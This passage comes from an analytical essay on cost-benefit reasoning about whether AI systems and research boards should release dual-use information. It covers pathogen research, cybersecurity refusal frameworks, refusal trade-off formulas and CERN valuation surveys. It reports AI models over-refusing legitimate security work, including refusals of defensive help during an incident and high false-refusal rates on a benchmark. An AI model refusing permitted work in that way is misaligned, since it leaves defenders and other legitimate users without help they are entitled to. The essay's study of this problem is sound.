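Casagrande later returned to the benefits, which his study had described only in words. *A Simple Benefit Assessment Framework to Support Decisions on Human Pathogen Research* (Greene and Casagrande, 2022) presents a flowchart of six yes-or-no questions that leads to one of five grades, from "Extremely uncertain benefits" to "More certain benefits". The questions are mainly about whether the pathogen is circulating in people or domestic animals, whether the variants under study are circulating or likely to evolve, and whether the work is meant to produce a countermeasure. A reviewer doesn't need to be an expert or to predict what the study will find.

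The benefit grade describes an upper limit. Research on a disease can't prevent more harm than the disease would cause, so reviewers assume the research works perfectly and ask how much harm there is to prevent. If even that much benefit would not justify the risk, they can skip the technical arguments about whether the research would succeed.

Greene and Casagrande want reviewers to assess public health benefit, scientific merit, accident risk and misuse risk separately. Reviewers would rate the biologist's discovery about immunity under scientific merit. This approach suits people who think nobody can quantify the benefits of basic research.

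Her virus is circulating, so the answer would do well at the start of the flowchart. The variant she asks about may not be circulating, and if it is unlikely to arise naturally, the benefit grade falls. The misuse risk rises for the same reason, because an answer about a variant that few people have thought of gives an attacker new information. The two grades are therefore not independent evidence, and a reviewer who treats a low benefit grade and a high misuse grade as two separate reasons to reject the answer may be counting one fact twice.

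### Ratings for cybersecurity requests

Developers of AI systems can't send every question to a panel. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) sets out a way to rate requests in advance. Its starting point was that three leading models refused a request but complied with another that asked for identical actions, because the opening words differed. Security experts therefore rated requests by their technical content and ignored the user's stated intent. When two similar requests seemed to deserve different answers, the experts revised the categories until the ratings separated them.

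| Dimension | What it measures | Grades, lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive action contribution | How much of an attack the model would carry out | 4, from almost none to near-full automation |
| Offensive risk | Likelihood and severity of harm if the user is hostile | 5, from negligible to catastrophic |
| Technical complexity | Expertise that the response demonstrates | 4, from non-expert to more than 10 years' experience |
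| Defensive benefit | How far the response could improve the user's defences | 4, from negligible to essential |
| Expected frequency | How often legitimate users ask for this | 5, from extremely rare to extremely common |

Technical complexity counts toward both harm and benefit, because an expert-level answer does more for an attacker or a defender who lacks the skill.

These grades allow 4 × 5 × 4 × 4 × 5 = 1,600 combinations, and a policy has to specify a response to each. Linder and colleagues don't recommend a single policy, because they think the choice depends on how much risk an organisation will tolerate. They give three decision trees as examples. The strictest uses two dimensions and allows a request only if its offensive risk is low and its defensive benefit is at least moderate.

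That policy ignores much of the information in the ratings. The researchers compare two requests for a way to make a script run automatically, one on a Cisco network device and one when a user logs in to Windows. The Windows request has lower risk, needs less skill and is much more common among legitimate users, but the strict policy rules out both because their defensive benefit is negligible. Taken literally, it would also rule out converting image files between formats, which the experts also gave the lowest grade for defensive benefit. A developer would presumably apply it only to requests that a filter had already marked as security-related.

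The framework also counts benefits and harms differently. Linder and colleagues estimate defensive value across all users, but they estimate harm for a single response and assume that the user is hostile. No dimension measures how many of the people asking are hostile, and a low frequency among legitimate users is only weak evidence that many are. The researchers suggest adding the frequency of hostile use in the future, which would be the most useful addition for anyone who wants to turn the ratings into probabilities.

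### What developers' published rules say

The constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 combines fixed limits with the weighing of benefits and harms. For most requests, the model is meant to consider how likely, severe and reversible the harm would be, how many people it would affect, and whether the information is freely available. It is meant to weigh these against benefits that include educational, creative and economic value. The constitution does not specify how much benefit offsets a given harm and relies on the model's overall judgement.

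It also asks the model to imagine everyone who might plausibly send the same message and to choose the best policy for the whole group. Some tasks are dangerous enough to refuse even if only one person in a million would misuse them, while others are acceptable even if most of the people asking mean harm. No benefit can override a few prohibitions, including one on serious help with weapons capable of mass casualties.

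The 2025 editions of OpenAI's Model Spec take a similar approach. They prohibit detailed, actionable instructions for causing serious harm. In ordinary dual-use cases, they favour giving factual help without the directly harmful part. For chemical, biological and nuclear topics, they accept that caution will make the model less useful to some legitimate users. Neither company's document states how much legitimate use the company is prepared to lose.

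### An exchange rate left to the deployer

*The Uncontrolled Variable* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, September 2026), a study of refusals, shows what such a statement would involve. The researchers attached a blank image to requests sent to models that can read pictures, which made several models more cautious. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 63 of 100 harmless but sensitive-sounding requests with the image, up from 12 without it. On a matched set of 100 harmful requests, successful attacks fell from 18 to none.

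Whether this trade is worthwhile depends on how much worse a harmful completion is than a false refusal. Zhang and colleagues call that factor k and give its break-even value as

k* = ((1 − π) ÷ π) × (rise in false refusals ÷ fall in harmful completions),

where π is the share of requests that are harmful. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 the last term is 51 ÷ 18, or about 2.8. If half of the requests were harmful, the extra caution would pay off when one harmful completion was at least 2.8 times as bad as one false refusal. If 1 in 100 were harmful, the factor would be 99 × 2.8, or about 280.

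The researchers leave the choice of k to whoever deploys the model. They don't add the two kinds of error together, because a simple total would treat a false refusal and a harmful completion as equally bad. Nobody chose the trade-off in this case, since it came from a quirk in the models. The formula would work just as well for a deliberate change in policy, provided that the harmful completions are of roughly similar severity, because a single k can't cover both a rude joke and a weapon.

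### The weights inside a fixed rule

The main objection to separate ratings is that they only postpone weighing benefit against harm. A panel can hesitate over two ratings, but software needs a decision for every combination of them, and a complete set of decisions implies weights even if no one wrote them down.

A policy that rates benefit and harm separately can be equivalent to a cost-benefit rule on a common scale. For example, a policy could use Linder and colleagues' grades for defensive benefit and offensive risk. It always allows requests with negligible risk, allows low risk if the benefit is at least moderate, medium risk if it is at least significant, and high risk only if it is essential, and never allows catastrophic risk. The benefit grades can be numbered 1 to 4, from lowest to highest. Each risk grade can then be given the lowest benefit number at which the policy allows the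 request, which is 1 for negligible, 2 for low, 3 for medium and 4 for high. Catastrophic risk gets 5, above every benefit grade. The policy allows a request exactly when its benefit number is at least its risk number, which is the cost-benefit rule.

The same construction works for every two-rating policy in which more benefit or less risk never turns a release into a refusal. This includes the strictest example policy, whose weights count even an essential defensive benefit for less than a medium risk.

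A defender can reply that many other sets of numbers would produce the same verdicts. For example, risk numbers of 1, 2, 30, 400 and 5,000 work if the benefit numbers are 1, 2, 30 and 400. The policy therefore fixes an order, not a value in dollars or life-years, and someone who thinks that some of these goods are on a par can treat the weights as a description of the policy rather than of the goods. That is right, but the order still needs a defense. Somebody decided that significant protection is enough to justify medium risk, and users who lose by that decision can reasonably ask why.

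### How grades can reverse the order

Ratings that only show order can also rank risks wrongly. The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox showed this in his 2008 article *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* A risk matrix is a grid that rates each risk by combining a grade for probability with a grade for severity. Cox proved that such grids can give a higher rating to the smaller risk. He also found that decisions based on them can be worse than random when more likely events tend to be less severe.

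Dangerous answers may well follow that pattern, with small harms common and enormous ones rare. Suppose a developer grades the rise in probability as high if it is at least 10 in a million, and the severity as high if it is at least 100,000 life-years. It withholds an answer if both grades are high and releases it otherwise. The developer reviews two answers, each with a benefit of 10 life-years.

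| | Rise in probability | Severity | Grades | Expected harm | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 11 in a million (high) | 110,000 life-years (high) | high, high | 1.2 life-years | withhold |
| Answer B | 9 in a million (low) | 10 million life-years (high) | low, high | 90 life-years | release |

The developer gives up a net gain of about 9 life-years from Answer A and takes a net loss of 80 from Answer B. Both verdicts are wrong, and deciding each by coin toss would lose less than half as many life-years on average. The errors occur even though every grade was correct, because "high" covers both 110,000 and 10 million life-years.

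Narrower bands reduce ranking errors. If every grade covers a factor of ten, the developer can add the probability grade to the severity grade. Answers whose totals differ by two or more will then always be in the right order, though those whose totals differ by one may not be. But graders who can place an event within a factor of ten are already making rough numerical estimates, so using narrower bands removes much of the difference between this view and cost-benefit analysis.

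Linder and colleagues' scale for offensive risk doesn't have bands of this kind. Its top category runs from disruption that may cost lives to the collapse of essential services across several countries. Its raters sometimes disagree, for instance about how much expertise it takes to extract data from a Windows password database. The researchers recommend combining several people's labels, which for ordinal grades like these means taking the middle one.

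### Whether people can review the judgement

Defenders of separate ratings can accept most of this. Their best reply is that people can correct a judgement even if it isn't a formula. If reviewers publish their grades, reasons and verdicts, a critic can dispute the accident estimate without also disputing the value of vaccines. When a single net figure changes, readers may not be able to tell whether the estimate of benefit or of harm has changed.

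The gain-of-function assessment gives this reply mixed support. Lynn Klotz, a fellow at the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, had less than a month before a board meeting to respond to Gryphon's thousand-page report. *A Commentary and Analysis of Chapter 6 in Gryphon Scientific's Report* (Klotz 2015) covers only the chapter on accidents, the part with the numbers. Greene and Casagrande concede that outsiders can't easily review qualitative judgements. They cite experts who disagreed about whether gain-of-function research helps to develop drugs and vaccines, with no obvious way to settle the disagreement.

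Some checks don't depend on expert opinion. An auditor can search a developer's records for pairs of requests in which the system released the answer with less benefit and more risk but withheld the other. This is a mistake however benefit is weighed against risk. A second group can grade a sample of requests without seeing the first grades, which would show how much the verdicts depend on who did the grading. Both checks suit AI systems better than research boards because an AI system makes enough decisions to compare.

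Separate ratings would miss errors caused by withholding information. In 2013 the *Journal of Infectious Diseases* published a paper on a new botulinum toxin that seemed to resist the available antisera. Its editors withheld the toxin's genetic sequence until an antidote existed, which Imperiale and Casadevall describe as a responsible choice given the threat. Without the sequence, other scientists couldn't verify the claim or start work on a countermeasure. Later work showed that existing antisera did neutralise the toxin, so the danger was much smaller than the editors had believed.

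## Whether defensive value can be counted in the same unit as harm

Reviewers who rate benefit and harm separately often doubt that the two can be measured in the same unit. This doubt is weakest when the benefit is defence, because the help given to attackers and to defenders both change the expected loss from the same attack. For example, an answer about a software flaw can help one person attack a system and another repair it.

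### When the badness of the attack cancels

Suppose an attack has probability p over the next year if the system withholds an answer, and p + d if it releases the answer. The attack would cause a loss L. Defenders who have the answer avoid a share r of that loss, for example by repairing some machines in time. The expected loss is then

- p × L if the system withholds the answer;
- (p + d) × (1 − r) × L if it releases the answer.

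L multiplies both lines, so it cancels when they are compared. Release lowers the expected loss if

r > d ÷ (p + d).

With p at 1% and d at 0.1 percentage points, the break-even value of r is 0.1 ÷ 1.1, or about 9%. Release lowers the expected loss from 1% of L to 0.99% if defenders avoid 10% of the loss, but raises it to about 1.01% if they avoid only 8%.

This is the cost-benefit rule, but you can use it without pricing a life. The loss L can be a million dollars or 10,000 deaths. It can also be a mixture, such as a hospital's money and the lives of patients whose treatment an attack delays, provided that the defence reduces every part of the loss by the same share. People who think that lives and money have no common measure can then accept the result, though they could fairly object if the answer protected the hospital's accounts but not its patients.

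In this condition, d must be the rise in risk before defenders use the answer, because otherwise their work counts twice. The effect of d depends on its size relative to p. A rise of 0.1 percentage points on a baseline of 0.1% doubles the risk, so defenders would have to avoid half the loss to offset it. For an answer exactly at the harm-only threshold of 0.01, withholding is right only if defenders would avoid less than about 1% of the loss.

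Defence can also discourage attacks. *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (2025) sets out a model in which attackers go ahead only if the chance of success times the value of the target exceeds the cost. If an attack on a $1 million target costs $10,000, the attacker expects to gain $2,000 at a 1.2% chance of success and to lose $1,000 at 0.9%. A defence that cuts the chance from 1.2% to 0.9% would therefore deter a rational attacker entirely, and an answer that raises it from 0.9% to 1.2% would make the attack profitable in expectation. The paper predicts that AI will help attackers sooner than defenders.

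### Victims who cannot use the answer

The condition assumes that the people at risk are also the people who get help. CSIS, an American think tank, doubts this for cyberattacks. Its *Who Pays?* suggests that organisations with the money and connections to obtain the most capable models will probably suffer fewer breaches, while small firms may suffer most within the United States. According to *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), there are more software flaws than attackers have the capacity to exploit. If so, some organisations are safe only because attackers have not had time to target them, and AI that saves attackers time would end that protection.

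If a share w of the losses falls on victims who can't use the answer, the defenders' savings apply only to the rest, and the condition becomes r × (1 − w) > d ÷ (p + d). The table gives the smallest r at which release breaks even.

| Rise in attack probability, as a share of p | Every victim can use the answer | A quarter of losses fall on victims who can't | Half of losses fall on victims who can't |
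|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 1.3% | 2% |
| 10% | 9% | 12% | 18% |
| 50% | 33% | 44% | 67% |
| 100% | 50% | 67% | 100% |
| 250% | 71% | 95% | impossible |

A result can pass this test and still be unfair. In the example with p at 1%, suppose half the losses fall on firms that can't use the answer, and the other firms avoid 20% of theirs. Total expected loss falls by 1%, but the unprotected firms' expected loss rises by 10%. L still cancels from the total, but somebody has to decide whether the protected firms' gain justifies the unprotected firms' loss.

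### Defenders who act late

Attackers can use a flaw as soon as they know about it, whereas defenders have to write a patch and get people to install it. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026) examines malware that spreads between machines by itself and destroys or encrypts their data. Between 2008 and 2014, half of users had installed a patch after about 100 days. Halstead and Righetti think 90% of users of popular software may now do so within two weeks to three months. They expect AI that finds and exploits flaws to raise the risk of worms before users install patches. Defenders might begin to benefit more than attackers after 6 to 12 months, as software that developers have checked with AI replaces older versions.

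The decision can therefore depend on how far ahead the developer looks. Suppose release makes attacks 10% more likely in every month, while defenders avoid 15% of losses from the fourth month on. Expected losses are then 10% higher than without release for the first three months and 6.5% lower after that. Release breaks even after about 7.6 months, so a developer should withhold the answer if it counts losses over six months but release it if it counts a full year. Halstead and Righetti suggest that developers setting capability thresholds should look 6 to 12 months ahead, a range that includes this break-even point.

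Models of patching show how much defenders' speed matters. *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) gives an illustration in which AI makes attackers four times as fast and quadruples the arrival rate of new flaws. If defenders stay at their old speed, the expected size of the attack surface, the stock of flaws still open to attack, rises from 42.48% to 80.54% on the model's scale. If defenders also became four times as fast, the backlog would not grow, because everything in a model of this kind would happen at four times the speed. But four times as many exploits would then occur each month.

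*Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) adds that attackers may gather around an open flaw. In its model, the expected total number of exploits stays finite only if attacker activity grows more slowly than both the discovery of flaws and their repair. Near that boundary, a fixed d describes the effect of release poorly, because slightly faster attackers could cause much greater losses.

One policy aimed at this delay would give vetted defenders access to an unrestricted model four months before anyone could download it. Halstead and Righetti asked cybersecurity experts and forecasters about this policy. The median respondent in each group expected it to reduce the risk of worms compared with immediate open release, but several respondents doubted that four months would be enough, and estimates of the reduction varied widely.

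### Help against a different threat

When an answer makes one event more likely and protects against another, there are two losses, L₁ and L₂, and neither cancels. If p₂ is the probability of the second event and r the share of its loss that defenders avoid, release is better when

r × p₂ × L₂ > d × L₁.

If both losses are deaths, the developer needs only their relative size. If they differ in kind, the developer again needs an exchange rate. For example, suppose an answer saves banks $3 million in expected fraud but adds 0.2 expected deaths from attacks on hospitals. At a VSL of $14.2 million, the added deaths count as $2.8 million and the system releases the answer. At the high estimate used by the US health department, $21.5 million, they count as $4.3 million and the system withholds it.

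The biologist's question is partly defensive, because a health agency could use the answer to prepare for natural outbreaks. Harm and defensive value can both be counted in deaths, but the developer would still need an estimate of how many deaths preparation avoids.

### Estimating what a defence saves

Analysts estimate the losses a defence avoids by subtracting the losses with it from the losses without it. *Epidemiological and economic impact of pandemic influenza in Chicago* did this for vaccination. The researchers assigned each case of flu to one of four outcomes, from illness without medical care to death, and gave each a cost that depended on the patient's age and risk group. They compared the costs with and without a vaccination campaign in a moderate, strong and catastrophic pandemic. The net benefit was the saving from better health minus the cost of vaccination.

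For cybercrime, even the loss without new AI is uncertain. Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti (2026), in *Global Cybercrime Damages*, reviewed 27 estimates and found figures from tens of billions of dollars to tens of trillions. Their own estimate scales up a British survey of businesses and an American survey of individuals, then adds global spending on security:

- about $200 billion a year in direct losses to individuals;
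- about $200 billion in losses and response costs for businesses;
- about $100 billion in other defence spending.

The total damage is about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. A defence that prevented 1% of this damage would save $5 billion a year, or between $1 billion and $10 billion across the interval. The total includes defenders' own spending, so an answer that led firms to buy more protection could appear to increase the damage. Lukosiute and colleagues warn that the data are too poor to detect small changes caused by AI. A developer could probably never confirm that one answer had reduced the damage.

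### Models of the harm from AI-enabled attacks

In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) start from the $500 billion. For each type of attack, they multiply the number of attempts a year by the chance of success and the loss per success, both with and without AI. They add up the differences and scale the total to how widely a model is available. Their central figures imply that public access to a model like Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic did not release generally, would add about $67 billion of harm a year.

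The calculation leaves out what defenders would save. To offset the added harm, they would have to avoid about 12% (67 ÷ 567) of all cyber losses. This percentage is the same whether cybercrime costs $100 billion a year or $1 trillion, because the added harm scales with the baseline. It does depend on the values assumed for how much AI helps attackers, which Anterola and colleagues chose for illustration.

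Other estimates of that help vary a lot. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) modelled nine kinds of attack, from ransomware on small firms to disruption of infrastructure. For one scenario, nine security experts estimated how AI would change the number of attackers, their attempts, their chance of success and the damage. Language models simulating experts made the same estimates for all nine scenarios. In the model, AI raised expected losses in seven. Where the two sets of estimates could be compared, the human experts predicted much larger increases, sometimes more than ten times larger. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact figures.

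In the worm study, Halstead and Righetti asked respondents to imagine a harder case for defenders, in which AI let a quarter of moderately skilled hackers write the powerful exploits that such worms need. They surveyed only 17 to 21 people per round, and did so before Mythos appeared.

| Median respondent | Chance of a worm causing at least $10 billion of damage in 2026 | Expected damage from all such worms in 2026 | Further reduction in damage needed to return to the baseline |
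|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | about 12%, rising to 41% | $15 billion, rising to $67 billion | 78% |
| Superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) | 5%, rising to 15% | $10 billion, rising to $33 billion | 70% |

Halstead and Righetti find the baseline damages implausible, since past worms suggest about $1 billion a year. Using a separate risk model that multiplies attackers' capability, their willingness to attack and the damage, they estimate the increase at roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year. The percentages in the last column would still hold if respondents had overstated both damage figures by the same factor. These percentages are reductions beyond whatever respondents already expected from defenders, because the scenario assumed a model that anyone could download and use for attack or defense.

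### Pandemic preparedness

Pandemic estimates add up the expected losses from outbreaks of each severity in a given year. *Pandemic risk* counts lost income and a value for lost lives, and including the lives made the estimated loss from influenza pandemics several times larger. Including them matters a great deal to a government comparing the loss with the price of a vaccine programme, but less when an answer both raises and lowers the risk of the same pandemic, because leaving them out shrinks both the estimated harm and the estimated benefit.

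*Global health 2050*, a report on halving premature death by mid-century, estimates an almost one in four chance of a pandemic at least as severe as COVID-19 over the coming decade. It cites an estimate that respiratory pandemics will kill an average of 2.5 million people a year, 1.6 million from influenza and 0.9 million from coronaviruses. Most years would have far fewer deaths, and a few would have many millions. According to the report, speeding up work on a universal influenza vaccine would be very valuable, because a vaccine against a new pandemic strain could now take a year or more to reach widespread use.

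If such a vaccine prevented 10% to 50% of pandemic influenza deaths, which average 1.6 million a year, having it a year earlier would save 160,000 to 800,000 lives on average. An answer with a 1 in 100,000 chance of bringing the vaccine forward by a year would then have an expected benefit of 1.6 to 8 lives. For an engineered outbreak that would kill 10 million people, the expected harm would equal this benefit if the answer raised the outbreak's probability by 1.6 to 8 in 10 million. All of these inputs except the 1.6 million are invented, and the chance that one answer speeds up a vaccine is the hardest to estimate.

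When analysts can't pin down the inputs to a cost-benefit comparison, they can show which values would change the conclusion. *A Cost–Benefit Analysis of Preparing National Veterinary Services for Transboundary Animal Disease* drew break-even frontiers for three regions of Africa and Asia. Spending on emergency preparation paid off under assumptions above a region's frontier and lost money under those below it. The method also let the researchers publish results without disclosing confidential budgets. An AI developer could similarly use it to explain a refusal without revealing details of its capability tests.

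### How much legitimate work refusals block

To estimate r, a developer needs to know how often refusals stop defenders. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. When Hugging Face responded, leading models refused to help with critical defensive work, and the company switched to open-weight models it could run itself. Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues (2026) cite this case in *CyberDualEval* as a reason for their benchmark, which measures how models handle both kinds of request.

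The benchmark has 430 tasks built on known software flaws and hacking-competition problems. Each has three phases, which the model is given separately: explain the flaw, write a proof of concept that triggers it, and write an exploit that achieves something an attacker wants. Saebo and colleagues treated every explanation as safe and every exploit as risky. Proofs of concept fall in between, so three security experts scored each from 1 to 4, with higher scores for those needing less work to turn into an attack. Scores of 1 and 2 counted as safe. This gave 587 safe requests and 703 risky ones.

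Pairs of experts gave the same score only about half the time, but they agreed 82% of the time on which side of the line a request fell. In a separate experiment that supports the line, Saebo and colleagues gave two open-weight models a working proof of concept and asked for an exploit. At score 4, one model's successes rose from 15 of 27 to 26 of 27, and the other's from 21 to 26.

They then tested ten models. Five of the seven closed models refused every risky request, but they also refused 28% to 62% of the safe ones. All five refused every proof of concept, whatever its score. GPT-6 Astra refused only 5 of the 430 requests for analysis, so nearly all of its mistaken refusals were of low-risk proofs of concept. Claude Opus 5.5 complied with 37.6% of safe requests, which means it also refused about half of the analysis requests. Filters run by the companies accounted for 99.5% of the closed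 models' refusals.

The other two closed models answered some risky requests and didn't distinguish them well from safer ones. Claude Opus 4.8 refused 93% of the lower-risk proofs of concept but only 76% of the higher-risk ones. The three open-weight models almost never refused, and completed 62% to 68% of safe requests and 59% to 64% of risky ones. Adding an innocent explanation didn't reliably help. When the prompt mentioned a lab assignment, Opus 5.5's compliance with safe requests in a 50-task sample fell from 53% to 37%.

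These results show that refusals block a good deal of ordinary security work, but not how valuable that work is. The benchmark counts a flaw in widely used server software and a competition puzzle as one task each, though repairing the flaw might prevent large losses and solving the puzzle prevents none. The software flaws it tests are already known, so finding them again protects nobody. The label "risky" also doesn't reflect how much defenders need the answer. A firm may want a high-scoring proof of concept to persuade its managers to take a system offline, but the benchmark counts refusing that request as correct.

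Work can still get done after a model refuses a request. Hugging Face switched to another model, so its loss was limited to any extra time and drop in quality. Attackers can switch too, and open-weight models completed most of the risky tasks. These alternatives reduce both d and r for a closed model's answer. Whether release still passes the break-even test depends on which shrinks more, and estimating that would require records of real repairs and attacks.

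## Whether knowledge with no known use can be priced

Defensive value can often be measured in the same unit as harm, but what virologists would learn about immunity from the biologist's answer may never prevent any harm. The value of the knowledge itself would have to make up her answer's shortfall of 10 life-years. Economists have tried to price such knowledge, mostly by asking people about particle physics.

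### Later uses and knowledge for its own sake

People can value a discovery for what it may lead to, or just because they would rather know. A finding about immunity might produce a vaccine in 20 years, and it might still be worth having if it never did. Economists call the value of later uses that nobody can yet predict *quasi-option value*. *Existence value* is a form of non-use value, the value people place on something they will never use themselves. It is the satisfaction of knowing that something exists or that someone has found it out. The idea comes from environmental economics, where people say they would pay to protect a forest they will never visit.

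After the US government paused funding for gain-of-function research in 2014, the National Academies held a workshop on its risks and benefits. *Potential Risks and Benefits of Gain-of-Function Research* (Institute of Medicine and National Research Council, 2015), a summary of the workshop, states that the benefits of fundamental research cannot be quantified for a risk-benefit analysis because nobody can predict what breakthroughs will come of it. The summary makes this claim after citing Ronald Atlas of the University of Louisville, who said that the benefits of basic biomedical research may be long term and not immediately evident.

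Knowledge with no known use can sometimes be priced even though no one can predict its later uses. An insurer can't predict which house will burn down but can still price fire insurance, because enough houses burn each year to give an average. Similarly, if a field of research has paid off at some average rate in health or income, analysts can estimate what more of it is worth. They can say much less about a single answer, just as an insurer can't learn much about one unusual building from the average fire. How much people value knowledge for its own sake doesn't depend on predicting later uses, so researchers can at least ask them.

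The lack of a figure for its benefits does not excuse a dangerous project from comparison. Christophe Fraser, an epidemiologist who spoke at the workshop, thought the indirect benefits of basic science were probably huge, but said that work on dangerous pathogens needs benefits that outweigh both its risks and the value of what else the money could have funded. He said most basic science never has to pass that test because its risks are very small.

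### What 1,022 students would pay

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, is a convenient case for studying the value of knowledge itself. Its Large Hadron Collider smashes protons and atomic nuclei together in a 27-kilometre ring. In 2012 physicists used it to find the Higgs boson, a particle whose existence helps to explain why other particles have mass. The discovery has no known practical use.

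*Willingness to Pay for Basic Research* (Catalano, Florio and Giffoni, 2016) reports a contingent valuation survey, which asks people what they would pay for a good that has no market. Interviewers questioned 1,022 students at universities in Italy, France, Spain and the UK between June 2014 and March 2015. Each student read a short description of the Large Hadron Collider, adapted from Wikipedia, and then answered three questions about money.

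| Question | Would pay | Would not pay | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would you contribute to research at the collider? (no sum mentioned) | 19% | 33% | 48% |
| Would you pay €30 once, giving up other spending? | 14% | 49% | 37% |
| What annual tax would you pay for 30 years? | 73% (8% chose €0.50, 22% chose €1, 43% chose €2) | 27% | not offered |

The researchers based the yearly sums on the physicist Fabiola Gianotti's remark that CERN costs each taxpayer "a cup of coffee per year".

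Their main estimate uses the €30 question. They dropped the 282 students who answered "don't know" to both the general question and the €30 one, which left 740. Of these, 147 would pay €30. They used a statistical model to estimate what the others might have paid, and capped each person's amount at €30. The mean was a one-time payment of €7.7 per person. If every refusal and "don't know" in the full sample had counted as zero, the mean would have been 147 × €30 ÷ 1,022, or about €4.3.

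Multiplying €7.7 by the 481 million adults in CERN's member states gives €3.7 billion. Catalano and colleagues got €4.7 billion by adding people in non-member countries that support the collider, such as the United States. They warn against taking the estimate at face value and think it is probably too low.

### The collider's accounts

Florio, Forte and Sirtori (2016), in *Forecasting the Socio-Economic Impact of the Large Hadron Collider*, used the same survey in a full cost-benefit analysis. Much of the collider's benefit doesn't depend on people valuing knowledge for its own sake. Students and young researchers who train there earn more later. Suppliers learn to make better equipment and sell it to other customers, and banks and hospitals use free software that physicists wrote for their own experiments. Visitors pay to travel to the site. Florio and colleagues also valued the time people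 spent on news about the collider, counting an average of two minutes per story.

| Benefits and costs to 2025 | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Training, plus a very small amount for publications | about €5.8 billion |
| Spillovers to suppliers and software users | about €5.3 billion |
| Non-use value of discoveries | €3.2 billion |
| Visits, exhibitions, websites and news | €2.1 billion |
| Total benefits | €16.4 billion |
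| Total cost | €13.5 billion |
| Net benefit | €2.9 billion |

Without the non-use value, the collider's costs would exceed its benefits by about €0.3 billion, so whether the project passes depends on the survey. Florio and colleagues put the chance that benefits exceed costs at about 90%, based on 10,000 simulations that varied 19 uncertain inputs. The simulations test how the result changes if the students' average answer is somewhat higher or lower, but not whether those answers measure the value of a discovery.

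Florio and colleagues set the value of unpredictable later uses at zero because nobody could estimate it. This partly concedes the workshop's claim, and it probably makes the total too low. But they also accept that the students may have been thinking of possible applications when they answered. In that case the €3.2 billion includes some of the value they had set at zero, and it isn't purely a price for knowledge.

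The two totals, €3.2 billion and €3.7 billion, come from different questions put to the same students, so they do not independently confirm each other. For the cost-benefit analysis, Florio and colleagues used the yearly tax. Their assumptions imply that an average payer contributes about €1.37 a year, or €41 over 30 years. They applied this only to the 73% of graduates who would pay something, and assumed that everyone without a degree would pay nothing. The other estimate applied €7.7 to every adult. The totals are similar because the cost-benefit analysis applied a sum about five times larger to roughly a sixth as many people.

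### Surveys of taxpayers and later valuations

Students don't represent the public well, so Florio and Giffoni (2020), in *A contingent valuation experiment about future particle accelerators at CERN*, surveyed a representative sample of 1,005 French taxpayers aged 18 to 74. Respondents compared a future in which CERN builds new accelerators with one in which it doesn't, then said whether they would accept a stated tax increase to pay for the accelerators. In one version of the questionnaire, the first sum was €3 a year. Those who accepted were then asked about €5, and those who refused about €2.

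A slim majority would accept higher taxes for CERN. The estimated willingness to pay was higher than what French citizens already paid towards CERN in taxes. The average adult across all the member states contributed €2.7 in 2019. This supports spending at least the current amount on CERN and suggests that the students were not unusual in being willing to pay something.

The CERN survey is weaker evidence about knowledge with no known use. Before the payment question, respondents read that CERN's technologies had found applications in medicine, archaeology, national security and other fields, so some may have been paying for practical benefits such as better hospital scanners. CERN staff also helped plan the questionnaire, and respondents knew that the laboratory would use the results to advise governments about its funding.

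CERN (2026) still cites willingness-to-pay surveys in a brochure for its proposed next machine, the Future Circular Collider. The laboratory, which has an obvious interest in the conclusion, claims that people value the collider at more than its annual cost to member states and that benefits exceed costs even under conservative assumptions.

*Assessment of the socio-economic benefits of CERN activities* (Rosemberg, Brown and colleagues, 2026), the newest full study of the laboratory, examined roughly the past 25 years of its work. *Socio-economic Impact Assessments of CERN Activities*, a summary by CSIL, one of the two consultancies that carried out the study, lists five ways CERN produces benefits: research and knowledge flows, suppliers, technology transfer, skills, and science diplomacy. Non-use value is not on the list. CERN (2026) reported in a press release about the study that its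 researchers produced more than 160,000 publications between 1989 and 2024, and that more than 1,300 patent applications refer to them. Some uses of basic research can therefore be traced afterwards, but that doesn't help predict which paper an inventor will need.

### Whether the students meant it

Nobody in these surveys paid anything, so the answers may suffer from *hypothetical bias*, the gap between what people say they would pay and what they actually pay. Of the 335 students who told Catalano and colleagues that they would not contribute to the collider, 156 chose a positive yearly tax a few minutes later. Opinions that change so easily are a weak basis for a €3 billion estimate, although these students may have changed their minds because they saw how small the sums were.

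The answers on timing are also hard to reconcile. Of the 1,022 students, 438 chose €2 a year for 30 years, or €60 in total, but only 147 would pay €30 at once. At least 291 students therefore accepted the larger total but not the smaller one. Someone who discounts future money at more than about 5% a year could give both answers consistently. It seems more likely that the students considered €2 negligible but €30 a noticeable expense.

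As precautions in their French survey, Florio and Giffoni had respondents sign a promise to answer honestly and told them that their opinions could influence real decisions about CERN. A promise may make people think harder, but their answers are still not actual payments.

A more basic doubt concerns what people are doing when they name a sum. In the early 1990s William Desvousges and his colleagues asked separate groups of Americans what they would pay to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 migrating birds from dying in oil ponds. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88. The number of birds hardly affected the amount people offered, a result called *insensitivity to scope*. Critics concluded that respondents were expressing concern for the birds more than valuing them.

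The CERN surveys of students are open to the same suspicion, because every student valued the same collider and no group was asked about one that would make half as many discoveries. The nearest thing to a check is a comparison of two surveys about the same machine. *Willingness-to-Pay for Science as a Public Good* (Florio and Giffoni, 2017) reports that 230 economics students in Milan were willing to pay €23 to €28 a year for discoveries at the collider. Over 30 years that is €690 to €840 each, around 100 times the €7.7 from the larger survey. The researchers asked different students about different sums, but neither difference makes the discoveries 100 times as valuable.

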